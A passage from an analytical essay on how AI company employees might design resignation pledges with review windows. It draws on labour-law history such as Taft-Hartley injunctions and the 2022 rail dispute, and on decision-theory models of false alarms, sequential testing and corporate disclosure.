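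The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application over Google UK by the same two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. This time, Google refused voluntary recognition in a letter of May 19, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that Google's offer of talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, opened a window of 20 working days, which the parties could extend by agreement, and delayed any application to force recognition.

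The unions did not apply to the arbitration committee until November, so a nominally four-week window became a delay of almost six months. The unions remained free to ballot for a strike, so this was not a cooling-off period, but it shows how easily talks can outlast their deadline when neither side loses much by continuing. Google gained time without having to improve its offer, and it could present the talks as evidence of good faith.

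While the talks went on, British unions gained a legal right, from October 30, to enter workplaces to recruit, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported that Google reached an access agreement three days later with Prospect, a different union. Prospect hopes to sign up enough of Google's 7,000 or more UK staff to seek recognition as well, and wants a say in how the company introduces AI. The agreement suggests that Google was willing to accept some union presence by then, though the new law gave it little choice.

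As of December 1, the recognition vote had not yet taken place. Steinhorn reported that the result would cover 1,200 employees and that organizers hoped more than half would take part. Managers had first tried to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic. Their later argument, about the limits of bargaining, is stronger. When a British union wins recognition through the arbitration committee, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, so a win would not by itself give the staff a say over military contracts.

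The research strikes that organizers discussed in May are not known to have happened. Sofia Liguori, the researcher who resigned over military work, told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford a strike, but that one was not close.

British notice law would make the original plan for these strikes difficult, because the plan relied on managers not noticing that staff were holding back work. A union could not officially organize this, because it would first have to hold a ballot and then tell Google 10 days ahead which groups of staff would take part. Employees who secretly held back work would be breaking their contracts without a union's protection, and Google could withhold their pay or discipline them.

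British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to block transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid, and the Court of Appeal held this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts.

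DeepMind's staff are asking for almost exactly that kind of term. A strike for a personal right to refuse military projects would therefore be easier to defend than a strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon deal. It would still carry some legal risk, since a senior judge later doubted that a union could turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding new contract wording. Organizers of a British pledge could learn from the case that a red line about what signatories can be made to do is easier to defend legally than one about what the company does.

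American AI employees may not follow the same route. One DeepMind researcher told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about military contracts, but that this worry could start its own union movement. The researcher added that some Anthropic employees were becoming interested in organizing, partly because of concerns about corporate governance. If they did organize, American limits on what a union can bargain over would affect them before any cooling-off period did.

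### The record of Taft-Hartley injunctions

The American emergency procedure has the best-documented record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed all 29 disputes in which presidents used it from 1947 to 1968, involving about two million workers. Courts granted all 25 injunctions that the government requested. The injunctions were effective in delaying strikes, stopping or preventing them in every case except a coal dispute of 1949–50, in which the miners stayed out even after their union president, John L. Lewis, told them to return.

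It was less successful at ending disputes. The figures for the 23 disputes that involved both a strike and an injunction are:

| How the dispute ended | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Settlement during the 80 days | 13 |
| Settlement after the 80 days, with no further strike | 3 |
| Settlement only after a strike that followed the 80 days | 7 |

In five of the last seven disputes, workers resumed a strike that the injunction had interrupted. In the other two, they struck for the first time after the injunction expired.

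Six of those seven disputes involved dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Their industry negotiated nine contracts and two mid-contract pay rises over the two decades, and used the emergency procedure seven times. A procedure meant for rare national emergencies had become almost a normal part of bargaining. Review windows in a pledge could become routine in the same way if the same people can open them repeatedly.

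The labour board began 15 ballots on the employer's last offer. Workers rejected the offer in 12 and accepted it in none, and the other three produced no official result. Workers had good reason to vote no, since accepting would have ended the dispute on the employer's terms. A no vote left room for better terms and showed publicly that they were still united. If signatories had to vote on whether to accept a company's final explanation, they might well treat the vote as a test of loyalty and pay less attention to the evidence.

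The injunction may not have caused the 13 settlements reached during the 80 days. Presidents intervened in unusually serious disputes, and nobody can observe how those disputes would have ended without a court order. In the 1951 dispute over copper and other metals, for example, the most important parties had reached an agreement the day before the board of inquiry first met. Rehmus, in *The Operation of the National Emergency Provisions*, argued that this strike would have ended at about the same time anyway.

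Rehmus was a federal mediator who took part in one of the first ten disputes and reviewed all of them in 1953. He found only one settlement that the delay had made possible, at a locomotive company's plant in Dunkirk, New York, and he credited even that one to intense mediation. He wrote of the Oak Ridge case that a delay could leave the parties "eighty days older but no wiser." A witness told Congress that the disagreement was as sharp when the injunction ended as when it began. The parties settled after the national union federation, worried about the atomic programme, sent someone to Tennessee to negotiate.

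He had a convincing explanation for the poor results. Negotiators in many industries settle only when a strike is hours away, because that is when delay becomes expensive. An injunction removes that pressure when it is most useful. The former head of the mediation service testified that his staff sometimes had to stop negotiations about two weeks before the deadline so that a board could form and report. Both sides then spent their time preparing a case for the board, which had no power to recommend a solution.

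The chance of an injunction could also distort bargaining before anyone asked for one. A company that wanted to keep production going had reason to hold out until the government stepped in. Rehmus suspected that some union leaders also welcomed an order to call off a strike that their members did not really want. Similarly, signatories to a pledge who were privately afraid to resign might support extending the review window for reasons that had little to do with the evidence.

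LeRoy and Johnson's *Death by Lethal Injunction* (2001) is harsher. It examines the 32 disputes in which presidents had sought injunctions up to then, and concludes that the orders seriously harmed strong unions in steel, shipping and the docks. In nearly every case these unions lost their strikes and did worse in bargaining. They also lost public sympathy, because the president had in effect told the country that they were a danger to it. It is hard to prove that the injunctions caused these losses, since unions in declining industries might have lost ground anyway. But it is reasonable to expect that a pause imposed just as a strike starts to hurt will usually favour the employer.

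Later cases have been broadly similar. The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions* (2023) counts 37 presidential interventions since 1947, and Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike* cites the same service as finding that the parties resolved their differences in about half of them. In the most recent, in 2002, employers had locked dockworkers out of 29 Pacific ports. The injunction therefore restrained the companies, which shows that a freeze on both sides can protect workers too. The two sides reached a tentative agreement before the injunction expired.

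### Evidence from Canadian contract negotiations

The effect of these rules is easier to measure in Canada, where each province regulates most of its private employers and the provinces have adopted and repealed different labour laws at different times. Researchers can therefore compare similar negotiations under different rules, whereas every American use of Taft-Hartley was a special case.

*The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (1999), by Peter Cramton, Morley Gunderson and Joseph Tracy, uses data on large private-sector contract negotiations from January 1967 to March 1993. Conciliation policies, which delay a strike while an official tries to bring the sides together, were largely ineffective in reducing the costs of strikes. Laws that banned replacement workers had much clearer effects, raising both union members' wages and dispute costs. Since the data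 were sufficient to detect those effects, the weak result for conciliation was probably not just due to a lack of statistical power.

The study cannot fully settle the question, because governments may tighten the rules after a bad run of strikes, which would make a helpful rule look useless. The negotiations also involved experienced unions and employers who had dealt with each other for years, knew the legal timetable, and could start early enough for the waiting period to expire on the day they wanted. A group of AI employees using a pledge for the first time, and their managers, would not have that experience.

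Another policy in the study, letting the parties reopen a contract before it expired, did appear to lower the costs of negotiation without favouring either the union or the employer. It might be worth copying in AI employee pledges. If signatories can revise an unclear red line once a year, they should have fewer disputes about its wording than if it stays fixed until somebody invokes it.

Few recent studies isolate the effect of a waiting period, as later Canadian research has focused on replacement workers. The evidence therefore comes mainly from old data, but it is fairly consistent in showing that waiting periods reliably postpone strikes and much less often prevent them.

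### The 2022 rail dispute

The largest recent American example involved about 115,000 freight rail workers in 12 unions. They had been negotiating since early 2020, and the National Mediation Board released them from mediation in June 2022, which started the first 30-day cooling-off period. President Biden appointed an emergency board in July. In August the board recommended pay rises of 24% over five years but only one additional day of paid leave, although the unions had asked for 15 days of sick leave.

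The final 30-day cooling-off period was due to end just after midnight on September 16. In its last week, railways began to restrict shipments of hazardous materials and Amtrak cancelled its long-distance passenger trains. Negotiators reached a tentative agreement on September 15 after talking through the night. The earlier stages had helped somewhat, because the emergency board's report narrowed the disagreement over pay. But the two sides reached a complete agreement only under the pressure of an imminent strike, after nearly three months of cooling off.

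The unions' members then voted on the agreement, and four unions rejected it. The largest of the four, which represented conductors, rejected it by less than two percentage points. The unions agreed to stay at work until early December while talks continued. Before that deadline, Congress passed a law imposing the September agreement on all 12 unions, including the four that had rejected it. A separate proposal for seven days of sick leave won 52 votes in the Senate, eight fewer than it needed.

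Congress had intervened in rail disputes many times before, so both sides could foresee this outcome. The railways had less reason to offer sick leave if they expected Congress to forbid a strike. Rehmus had noticed 70 years earlier that when someone else may impose a settlement, the party that expects to do well from it has an incentive to wait.

In August 2025, Air Canada's flight attendants gave 72 hours' notice of a strike, and the airline began cancelling flights before the notice ran out. Within hours of the walkout, Canada's labour minister ordered the dispute into binding arbitration. The attendants refused to return to work, even after a ruling that their strike was unlawful, and the union and the airline reached a tentative agreement a few days later. The government's order had less force than most observers expected because thousands of workers ignored it together.

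### A waiting period without a court

No judge can order either side of a private pledge to wait. If signatories promise to hold off for 14 days and the company promises nothing, they give it notice of a strike and get no freeze in return. The company can spend the two weeks moving work to other teams, as a British or Canadian employer can during a strike notice period. Hospitals have a good claim to such a warning because patients would suffer without it. An AI company has a similar claim only for work such as security monitoring, and a pledge could exempt those jobs from the walkout.

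The company might agree to a standstill if the signatories offered something in return. American dockworkers struck ports on the East and Gulf coasts in October 2024, and President Biden refused to use the Taft-Hartley Act. After three days the employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The union suspended the strike until January 15, 2025, so the two sides could negotiate over automation, and they settled a week before that date.

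The employers and the union agreed to this pause voluntarily. The employers could reopen their ports, while the union had secured the pay offer and shown that its members would strike. AI employees who have never stopped work together would have less to offer. They could still promise to keep the allegation private during the review window, which a company about to raise money or release a product might value.

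The poor record of cooling-off periods should not count too heavily against a review window, which is meant for establishing facts rather than negotiating. Railway workers and managers already knew what each side wanted in 2022, so they had little to learn from more time. But a week spent establishing facts could prevent a mistaken resignation.

A review window will establish the facts only if someone has access to the evidence and enough time to examine it. Taft-Hartley boards were supposed to investigate, but in four of the last five disputes up to 1968 they finished their initial inquiries in less than a day. By that period everyone already expected the injunction, and the report had become a formality.

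A pledge also lacks the law's penalty for acting early. An American union member who strikes during the 60 days can lose their job, so most wait. A signatory who resigns on the second day of a review window breaks only a promise to colleagues. The other signatories cannot prevent this, and a few early departures may not do much harm. A public accusation is more damaging, since the company could cite it as a reason to withdraw from a standstill. Signatories should agree before signing that nobody will speak publicly for the group during the window, but that anyone may report illegal conduct to a regulator.

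## How a second look reduces false alarms

Signatories to a pledge triggered by conduct can make two kinds of error. They can take full action over a breach that never happened (a false alarm), or fail to take it after a real breach (a missed crossing). Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. If the group only demands stronger proof before it resigns, it will have fewer false alarms but more missed crossings. Reducing both takes better evidence, which a review window gives the group time to find.

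### The arithmetic of a single review

Nobody knows how often AI employees' suspicions about their companies are correct, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose signatories of many pledges suspect 100 crossings, and 20 are real. Reviewers confirm 90% of the real crossings and clear the company in 80% of the other cases.

| | Act at once | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 80 | 16 |
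| Justified actions | 20, all prompt | 18, all delayed |
| Missed crossings | 0 | 2 |

Reviewing first prevents 64 false alarms, but it adds two missed crossings and delays 18 justified actions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on three costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real crossing, and D the harm from acting late on a real one, with M and D both measured against acting promptly. Acting at once costs 80F in total, while reviewing first costs 16F + 2M + 18D. Subtracting 16F from each side shows that review is better when

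64F > 2M + 18D.

The same reasoning applies to other error rates. If p is the share of suspected crossings that are real, s the share of real ones that reviewers confirm, and c the share of false ones that they clear, review is better when (1 − p)cF > p(1 − s)M + psD.

Suppose a missed crossing is ten times as bad as either a false alarm or a delay (M = 10, F = 1, D = 1). The harm from reviewing first is then 54, compared with 80 from acting at once. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

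| Change to the example | Act at once | Review first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 54 | Review |
| Only 10 of the 100 are real | 90 | 37 | Review |
| 50 of the 100 are real | 50 | 105 | Act at once |
| A missed crossing costs 25 | 80 | 84 | Act at once |
| Each delay costs 3 | 80 | 90 | Act at once |
| Reviewers confirm only 60% of real crossings | 80 | 108 | Act at once |
| Reviewers clear only half of the other cases | 80 | 78 | Review, barely |

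In this example, review stops being worthwhile when more than about 30% of suspicions are correct, when a delay does more harm than about 2.4 false alarms, or when reviewers confirm fewer than about 76% of real crossings. Review is therefore most useful to a group whose first suspicions are usually wrong. Signatories who suspect a crossing only after seeing a signed order to commit it have little to gain from a review. The example leaves out the possibility that the company repairs a breach during the review, which would spare everyone a resignation, and the possibility that some signatories drop out while they wait, which would make missed crossings more likely.

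The inequality compares review only with acting at once, but signatories can also do nothing. Ignoring all 100 suspicions would result in a loss of 20M. If late action achieves nothing, D equals M, and reviewing first results in a loss of 16F + 20M, which is worse than ignoring everything. With these error rates, review can be the best of the three choices only if waiting destroys less than seven-ninths of the benefit of prompt action. That limit is fairly easy to meet when a breach continues for months, but very hard to meet when the company can finish the act in a day.

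A positive review is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, reviewers confirm 34 suspicions, of which 18 are real, so a confirmed crossing has only a 53% chance of being real, well short of the 75% that the earlier example required before a mass resignation. One review of this quality would justify partial action if the standard is "more likely than not", but not resignation. A negative result is much more reliable, since only two of the 66 cleared cases are real. A second review of the 34 confirmed cases, equally accurate and based on fresh evidence, would raise the chance that a confirmed crossing is real to 84%, but it would also increase the number of missed crossings from two to almost four.

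None of these figures include crossings that nobody suspected. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit in medicine, where a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never gets the second test, however good it is. This may be an argument for review, because employees who know that a report leads straight to resignation will probably report only what they are nearly certain of. If a report leads first to a review, they are freer to report weaker suspicions, and the group may catch more real crossings overall even though reviewers miss a few.

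### Acting, clearing or waiting for more evidence

A review with one verdict at the end is a special case of a more general method, which came from a wartime problem. The US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard test fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how Captain Garret Schuyler objected to this test because he thought an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on the problem without completely solving it, then passed it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

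Before Wald's work, inspectors could save a second sample for cases where the first was equivocal, as the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* explains. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) generalized this approach. After every observation, the investigator accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or makes another observation. For a pledge, these choices are to act, to clear the company, or to keep looking.

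Wald's test measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations are if the company crossed the line than if it did not. The investigator chooses two tolerable error rates, α for false alarms and β for missed crossings, then acts when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the company when it falls to β/(1 − α). If signatories tolerate a 5% chance of acting against an innocent company and a 10% chance of missing a real crossing, they should act at a ratio of 18 and clear the company at about 0.105.

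In the invented example, reviewers confirm 90% of real crossings and 20% of false alarms, so each confirmation multiplies the ratio by 4.5. One confirmation is not enough to act on, but two independent confirmations bring the ratio to about 20, which is enough. A single clearance divides the ratio by eight, to 0.125, which is slightly too high for the group to stand down. Strictly, the group should look once more, although most groups would probably stop there.

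These thresholds depend only on the error rates, and the group still has to decide which error rates it can accept. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* sets out a later version of the problem, which derives the thresholds from the penalties for each mistake and each further observation. In its main example, the penalty is 25 for either mistake and 1.25 for each observation. The best rule is to keep looking while the probability is between about 26% and 79%. Doubling the penalty for an observation makes the investigator decide sooner and make more mistakes.

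This version also shows when waiting is never worthwhile. In the pledge's terms, a signatory is most undecided when the probability of a crossing is F/(F + M), because acting and standing down then have the same expected loss, FM/(F + M). Even a perfect answer could not reduce the expected loss by more than that, so if one more look adds at least as much loss, the group should decide immediately. With F = 1 and M = 10, the limit is about 0.9, slightly less than the loss from one false alarm. The formula assumes that waiting causes the same loss whether or not the company crossed the line, but in a pledge, most of the loss from waiting arises when the company did cross it.

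Stopping early can greatly reduce the evidence needed. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this method. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) compared it with a test that uses a fixed amount of evidence, using an idealized model in which evidence arrives continuously. If both error limits are the same, the method always needs between 36% and 75% less evidence on average. The reduction is 51% when each limit is 5%, and 58% when each is 1%. If the limits are unequal, the reduction can almost disappear for whichever hypothesis takes longer to establish, so signatories who fear one mistake far more than the other may not get a quick answer.

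A review window should still end as soon as the evidence is clear. If the outside evaluators can produce a report dated before the model first ran on the research servers, the group may be able to settle the engineer's suspicion in an hour instead of waiting two weeks. But Wald's test has no deadline, and it tends to run longest when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, for example if the company ran the model under restrictions that only partly satisfy the pledge. A pledge therefore needs a final date, and the group has to accept that it will sometimes decide on weaker evidence than it wanted.

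Extra reviews can make the decision worse if the group combines their results badly. Suppose signatories keep ordering reviews and act as soon as one is positive. An innocent company has a 20% chance of failing each independent review, so its chance of failing at least one of three is 49%. A company that has crossed the line could demand the opposite rule, that three reviews in a row must confirm the crossing, which would miss 27% of real crossings. Medical researchers call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". A pledge should fix the number of reviews in advance, or use a rule like Wald's that gives weight to every result.

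### When the second look uses the same evidence

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently of whatever misled the engineer. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a medical test for a disease so rare that one positive result means almost nothing, though many repetitions eventually give a reliable diagnosis. This works only if the repeated results are independent once the patient's true condition is taken into account. If something in a healthy patient's blood always sets off the test, ten positive results are no better evidence of the disease than one.

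A misleading log could have the same effect. Suppose the reviewers rely on the same faulty timestamp as the engineer in 40 of the 80 innocent cases and repeat the mistake. They clear 80% of the other 40, which is 32 companies instead of 64. The condition for review becomes 32F > 2M + 18D. With F = 1, M = 10 and D = 1 as before, the left side is 32 and the right side is 38, so acting at once is better. If reviewers repeated the mistake in every innocent case, the review would prevent no false alarms and would still cause delay.

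Fanshawe and colleagues describe one advantage of the dependence. When a patient must test positive twice, two tests that tend to agree on sick patients miss fewer of them. Likewise, reviewers who reread the engineer's logs would be less likely to overlook a real crossing that the logs show clearly. But the example has only two missed crossings, and the dependence does nothing to reduce false alarms, which are the main reason for the review. The same article cites work showing that further testing makes the overall result worse for some combinations of accuracy, disease frequency and cost.

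The reviewers' sources therefore matter more than the number of reviewers. If two engineers read the same dashboard, the same error can mislead both. Access records, the evaluators' own files, or an account from someone who configured the servers could each be wrong, but probably for different reasons. The second signatory in the illustrative clause can catch a careless reading of the logs, but needs another source to catch an error in the logs themselves.

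### When the company chooses the evidence

Fresh evidence can also mislead if the company decides where it comes from. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. By law, the prosecutor must report the full results of an investigation honestly, but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call.

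A perfect investigation would lead to a 30% conviction rate. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge sees a 50% chance of guilt for each of these 60 and convicts them all. The judge makes no error of logic and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win. Yet the judge gains nothing from it, because acquitting everyone would also have produced 30 wrong verdicts.

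An AI company would want the opposite verdict but could use the same method to get it. With F = 1 and M = 10, signatories should act whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The starting probability is 20%, so they would act every time without a review. Out of 100 cases, the investigation that best serves the company clears all 80 innocent ones and eight of the 20 real ones. Eight of the 88 cleared cases are therefore real, which is exactly 1 in 11 and not above the threshold, so the signatories have no reason to reject the result.

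There would be no false alarms, and the company could truthfully say so. But the signatories would miss eight real crossings at a loss of 10 each, for a total of 80, the same as if they had acted on every suspicion at once. They would also act late on the other 12, so they would be worse off than with no review. This could happen if auditors checked only some of the company's server clusters. They would never accuse an innocent company, but they would miss any breach on the clusters they did not visit.

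The model assumes that the company will not lie or conceal evidence, which is too generous. But it is too pessimistic about the signatories' prospects in another respect, because it assumes that whoever designs the investigation does not yet know the truth. Executives often know what their company did, so if managers refuse to release a record that would quickly clear them if they were innocent, the refusal is evidence against them. It is weak evidence when the record contains trade secrets and stronger when an outside auditor could read it in confidence. The best protection is for the signatories or their panel to choose the tests, ideally in the pledge, before anyone suspects wrongdoing.

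### Patience when people misread each other

A company and its employees usually deal with each other many times, and each side will sometimes misread the other. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), ran a laboratory experiment at Harvard to test how people handle such misreadings. Their 384 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players together do best if both cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by defecting. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of playing another with the same partner.

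In the main versions, a computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players knew the error rate and were told when the computer had reversed their own choice, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A player whose partner had just defected for the first time was in roughly the same position as the engineer with the logs.

When cooperating gave the partner at least twice what it cost, players whose partner had just defected for the first time kept cooperating in 63% to 67% of cases. The economists call this leniency, and the errors seem to have been the reason for it. In the version with the largest benefit, leniency was 66% at the usual error rate, 77% when errors were half as common, and 42% when there were none. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

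The researchers then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated how much each would earn against that mix of opponents. The table gives expected earnings in units. The column headings show the benefit of a cooperative act to the partner as a multiple of its cost.

| Strategy | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
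| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Stop for good after two rounds in a row with a defection | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Stop for good after three such rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Punish once after each defection (tit-for-tat) | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Punish once after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

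The second, third and fourth rows are the most relevant to a resignation pledge, because people who resign do not usually come back. In the last column, waiting for a second bad round before ending cooperation earned 16% more than ending it after the first, and waiting for a third earned still more. In the first column, where cooperation was worth little, each extra round of patience reduced earnings, and the best strategy was never to cooperate. If automation makes researchers less valuable to AI companies, relations between them could become more like that case, and patience would be harder to justify.

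Forgiveness means cooperating again after punishing, which is different from being patient before punishing. The last two strategies in the table allow forgiveness, and in the two right-hand columns they did much better than stopping for good after one defection. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When players care enough about the future and mistakes are rare, strategies that forgive earn more than strategies that never do, and tend to spread. This is an argument for a work stoppage over a resignation, since people who have stopped work can return if they turn out to be wrong.

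The experimental result seems solid. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists one of this study, published in 2016, and records it as successful. Applying the result to a pledge is harder. The players were anonymous, had equal power, and played about eight rounds with each partner for small sums. Employees may face only one serious crossing, and the company can do far more damage with it than a player could in one round. Most importantly, the players could not investigate a defection, so patience was their only protection against misreading it. Signatories who can investigate what happened need less patience.

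### Whether tolerance invites a first offence

A company that knows its first offence carries no penalty has a reason to commit one. The experiment partly supports this objection. Punishing once after two defections in a row is not a stable strategy, because an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating is never punished. Strategies that defected in the first round and then behaved patiently would have earned more than any the players used, by 0.2% to 0.9% in the two versions where cooperation was most valuable and by more than 5% where it was worth only twice its cost.

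Hardly anyone in the laboratory tried to take advantage of the free first offence. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that doing so did not fit people's intuitions about cooperating and that the gain was too small to notice. Players spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each decision, whereas a company's lawyers would have weeks to study a pledge and would probably notice a free first offence on the first reading.

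A review can reduce false alarms without letting a company's first offence go unpunished. Deterrence depends on how much a crossing increases the company's risk of losing staff. Suppose suspicion arises after 50% of real crossings and in 10% of quarters without one. If signatories act on every suspicion, the risk of mass resignation is 10% without a crossing and 50% with one, a difference of 40 percentage points. With the review from the first example, the risks are 2% and 45%, a difference of 43 points. The review slightly strengthens deterrence because it lowers the risk by 8 points for an innocent company but only 5 points for a guilty one. This holds only if the company cannot finish the disputed act and keep the benefit during the review.

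The objection is much stronger against a pledge that lets the company escape all consequences by repairing a confirmed breach, as the illustrative clause does. Suppose a breach is worth 5 to the company if nobody confirms it, and repairing it costs 1. With a 45% chance of confirmation, the company expects to gain 2.3 from the breach. If confirmation instead led to a resignation that cost the company 20, the company would expect to lose about 6.

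Removing the chance to repair would punish honest mistakes, so it is better to allow one repair. After one confirmed crossing, the next would lead to resignation even if the company offered to undo it. This resembles the strategy of stopping cooperation for good after two bad rounds in a row. With no errors in the game, an opponent can exploit that strategy by defecting once without penalty. But in the version where cooperation was most valuable, the strategy becomes stable when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. A player who deliberately uses up the other side's tolerance has none left if the next round goes wrong by accident. Similarly, a company that uses its one repair on a deliberate breach risks losing its staff over a later mistake.

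## What the company must explain, and by when

The company holds most of the records that signatories need during a review window, and signatories ask for them in their written demand for an explanation. No AI company is publicly known to have agreed to answer such a demand, so this exchange is a proposal. The nearest working models are whistleblower laws in the European Union and California.

### The questions and the evidence

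In the example of the engineer's logs, the demand might allege that a named model ran without restrictions on the research servers from March 3, before the outside evaluators had finished testing it. The company then has five questions to answer:

- Between which dates did the model run on those servers?
- What restrictions applied to it, and did anyone lift them?
- When did the evaluators finish their tests?
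- Who approved the run?
- Is the model still running, and will the company suspend it during the review?

A company can answer a vague question truthfully without committing to any facts, for example by saying that it takes safety seriously or that it believes it followed its policies. But if asked when the evaluators finished, it has to give a date.

For each question, the demand should also name the record that would settle it, such as the servers' access logs or the evaluators' signed report. Otherwise the company can choose whichever evidence suits it. A technical reviewer, acceptable to both sides and bound by a confidentiality agreement, could read these records and tell the panel whether they support each answer. The company should not have to send the records to all 120 signatories, who would see only its written reply and the reviewer's conclusions.

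In the 14-day window from the earlier illustrative clause, the company could have two days to acknowledge the demand, name the executive who will answer it, decide on a standstill and order staff to preserve the relevant records. The preservation order is urgent because many companies delete logs automatically after a set period. The written answers could be due on day five and the records on day ten, leaving the panel four days to decide.

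### Why silence can look like an admission

Signatories have no legal power to make the company answer, but an argument the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981 suggests they may not need it. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes it, if disclosure costs nothing and everyone knows that the other side has the information, all but those with the worst information will disclose it because silence looks suspicious, a process economists call unravelling.

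Suppose the company knows how many days its model ran before the tests finished, and the number is equally likely to be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. It can show the true record or say nothing, but it cannot forge a record. It wants the signatories to believe the number is as low as possible.

| Companies that stay silent | Average the signatories infer from silence | Companies that would do better by showing the record |
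|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 days | 10 days | 0 and 5 days |
| 10, 15 and 20 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| 15 and 20 days | 17.5 days | 15 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | None |

If every company stayed silent, the signatories would guess 10 days, so a company with a clean record would show it to avoid suspicion. Once the companies with the best records have spoken, the signatories assume worse of those still silent, which gives the next company a reason to speak. In the end only a company with the full 20 days says nothing, and the signatories can infer exactly what it did. This doesn't require the companies to be honest by nature, only that each dislikes being mistaken for a worse one.

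### Silence from a company with nothing to hide

The argument fails if the company may not have the information. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't know. Suppose there are 100 accused companies, and 50 have lost the relevant logs. The other 50 have records showing 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 days, with ten companies at each number. The 30 companies with 0, 5 or 10 days show their records, while the 20 with 15 or 20 days keep quiet. That leaves 70 silent companies, 50 of which don't know their number. The signatories' best estimate for a silent company is about 12 days, so a company with 20 days makes its breach look much smaller by saying nothing.

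If only ten of the 100 companies had lost their logs, those with 15 days would show their records as well. Signatories would then take silence to mean about 16 days. They can therefore learn more from silence if they already know which records the company keeps and for how long. In the pledge, they could ask the company to confirm this once a year, at a time when it faces no accusation.

The company may also have a lawful reason for secrecy. Server logs can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, and a contract with a government customer may forbid disclosure. In the example, suppose showing the record would hurt the company as much as being thought guilty of six more days. The reasoning can then stop early, with the companies at 10, 15 and 20 days all silent. Observers would take silence to mean 15 days, but a company with 10 days would suffer the equivalent of 16 by showing its record.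 If disclosure were worse than being thought guilty of the full 20 days, even a company with zero days would refuse.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that a cost prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. The paper also considers a manager who cannot afford to disclose but can publicly spend a smaller sum, and finds that an outcome in which investors learn everything is then always possible. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be to suspend the disputed run at its own expense. Signatories should give a company some credit for this, and the suspension protects them even if their suspicion turns out to be right.

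A company may also stay silent out of pride or because it relies on its reputation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites findings that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene ratings. Middling schools and restaurants have more to gain from distinguishing themselves from worse ones. An AI company with a good safety record might likewise think that its reputation makes a reply unnecessary. Its executives might also worry that replying to an unrecognized group of employees would oblige them to reply to every later group.

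These are reasons for signatories to be less suspicious of silence, but people seem more likely to be too trusting. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people who had to guess the withheld information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Signatories may face only one suspected crossing in their careers, so they would not get that practice. They may also want to believe the best of an employer they like. When they write the pledge, it is therefore better to decide how they will treat silence than to leave it to their judgement during a dispute.

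### How to treat silence and partial answers

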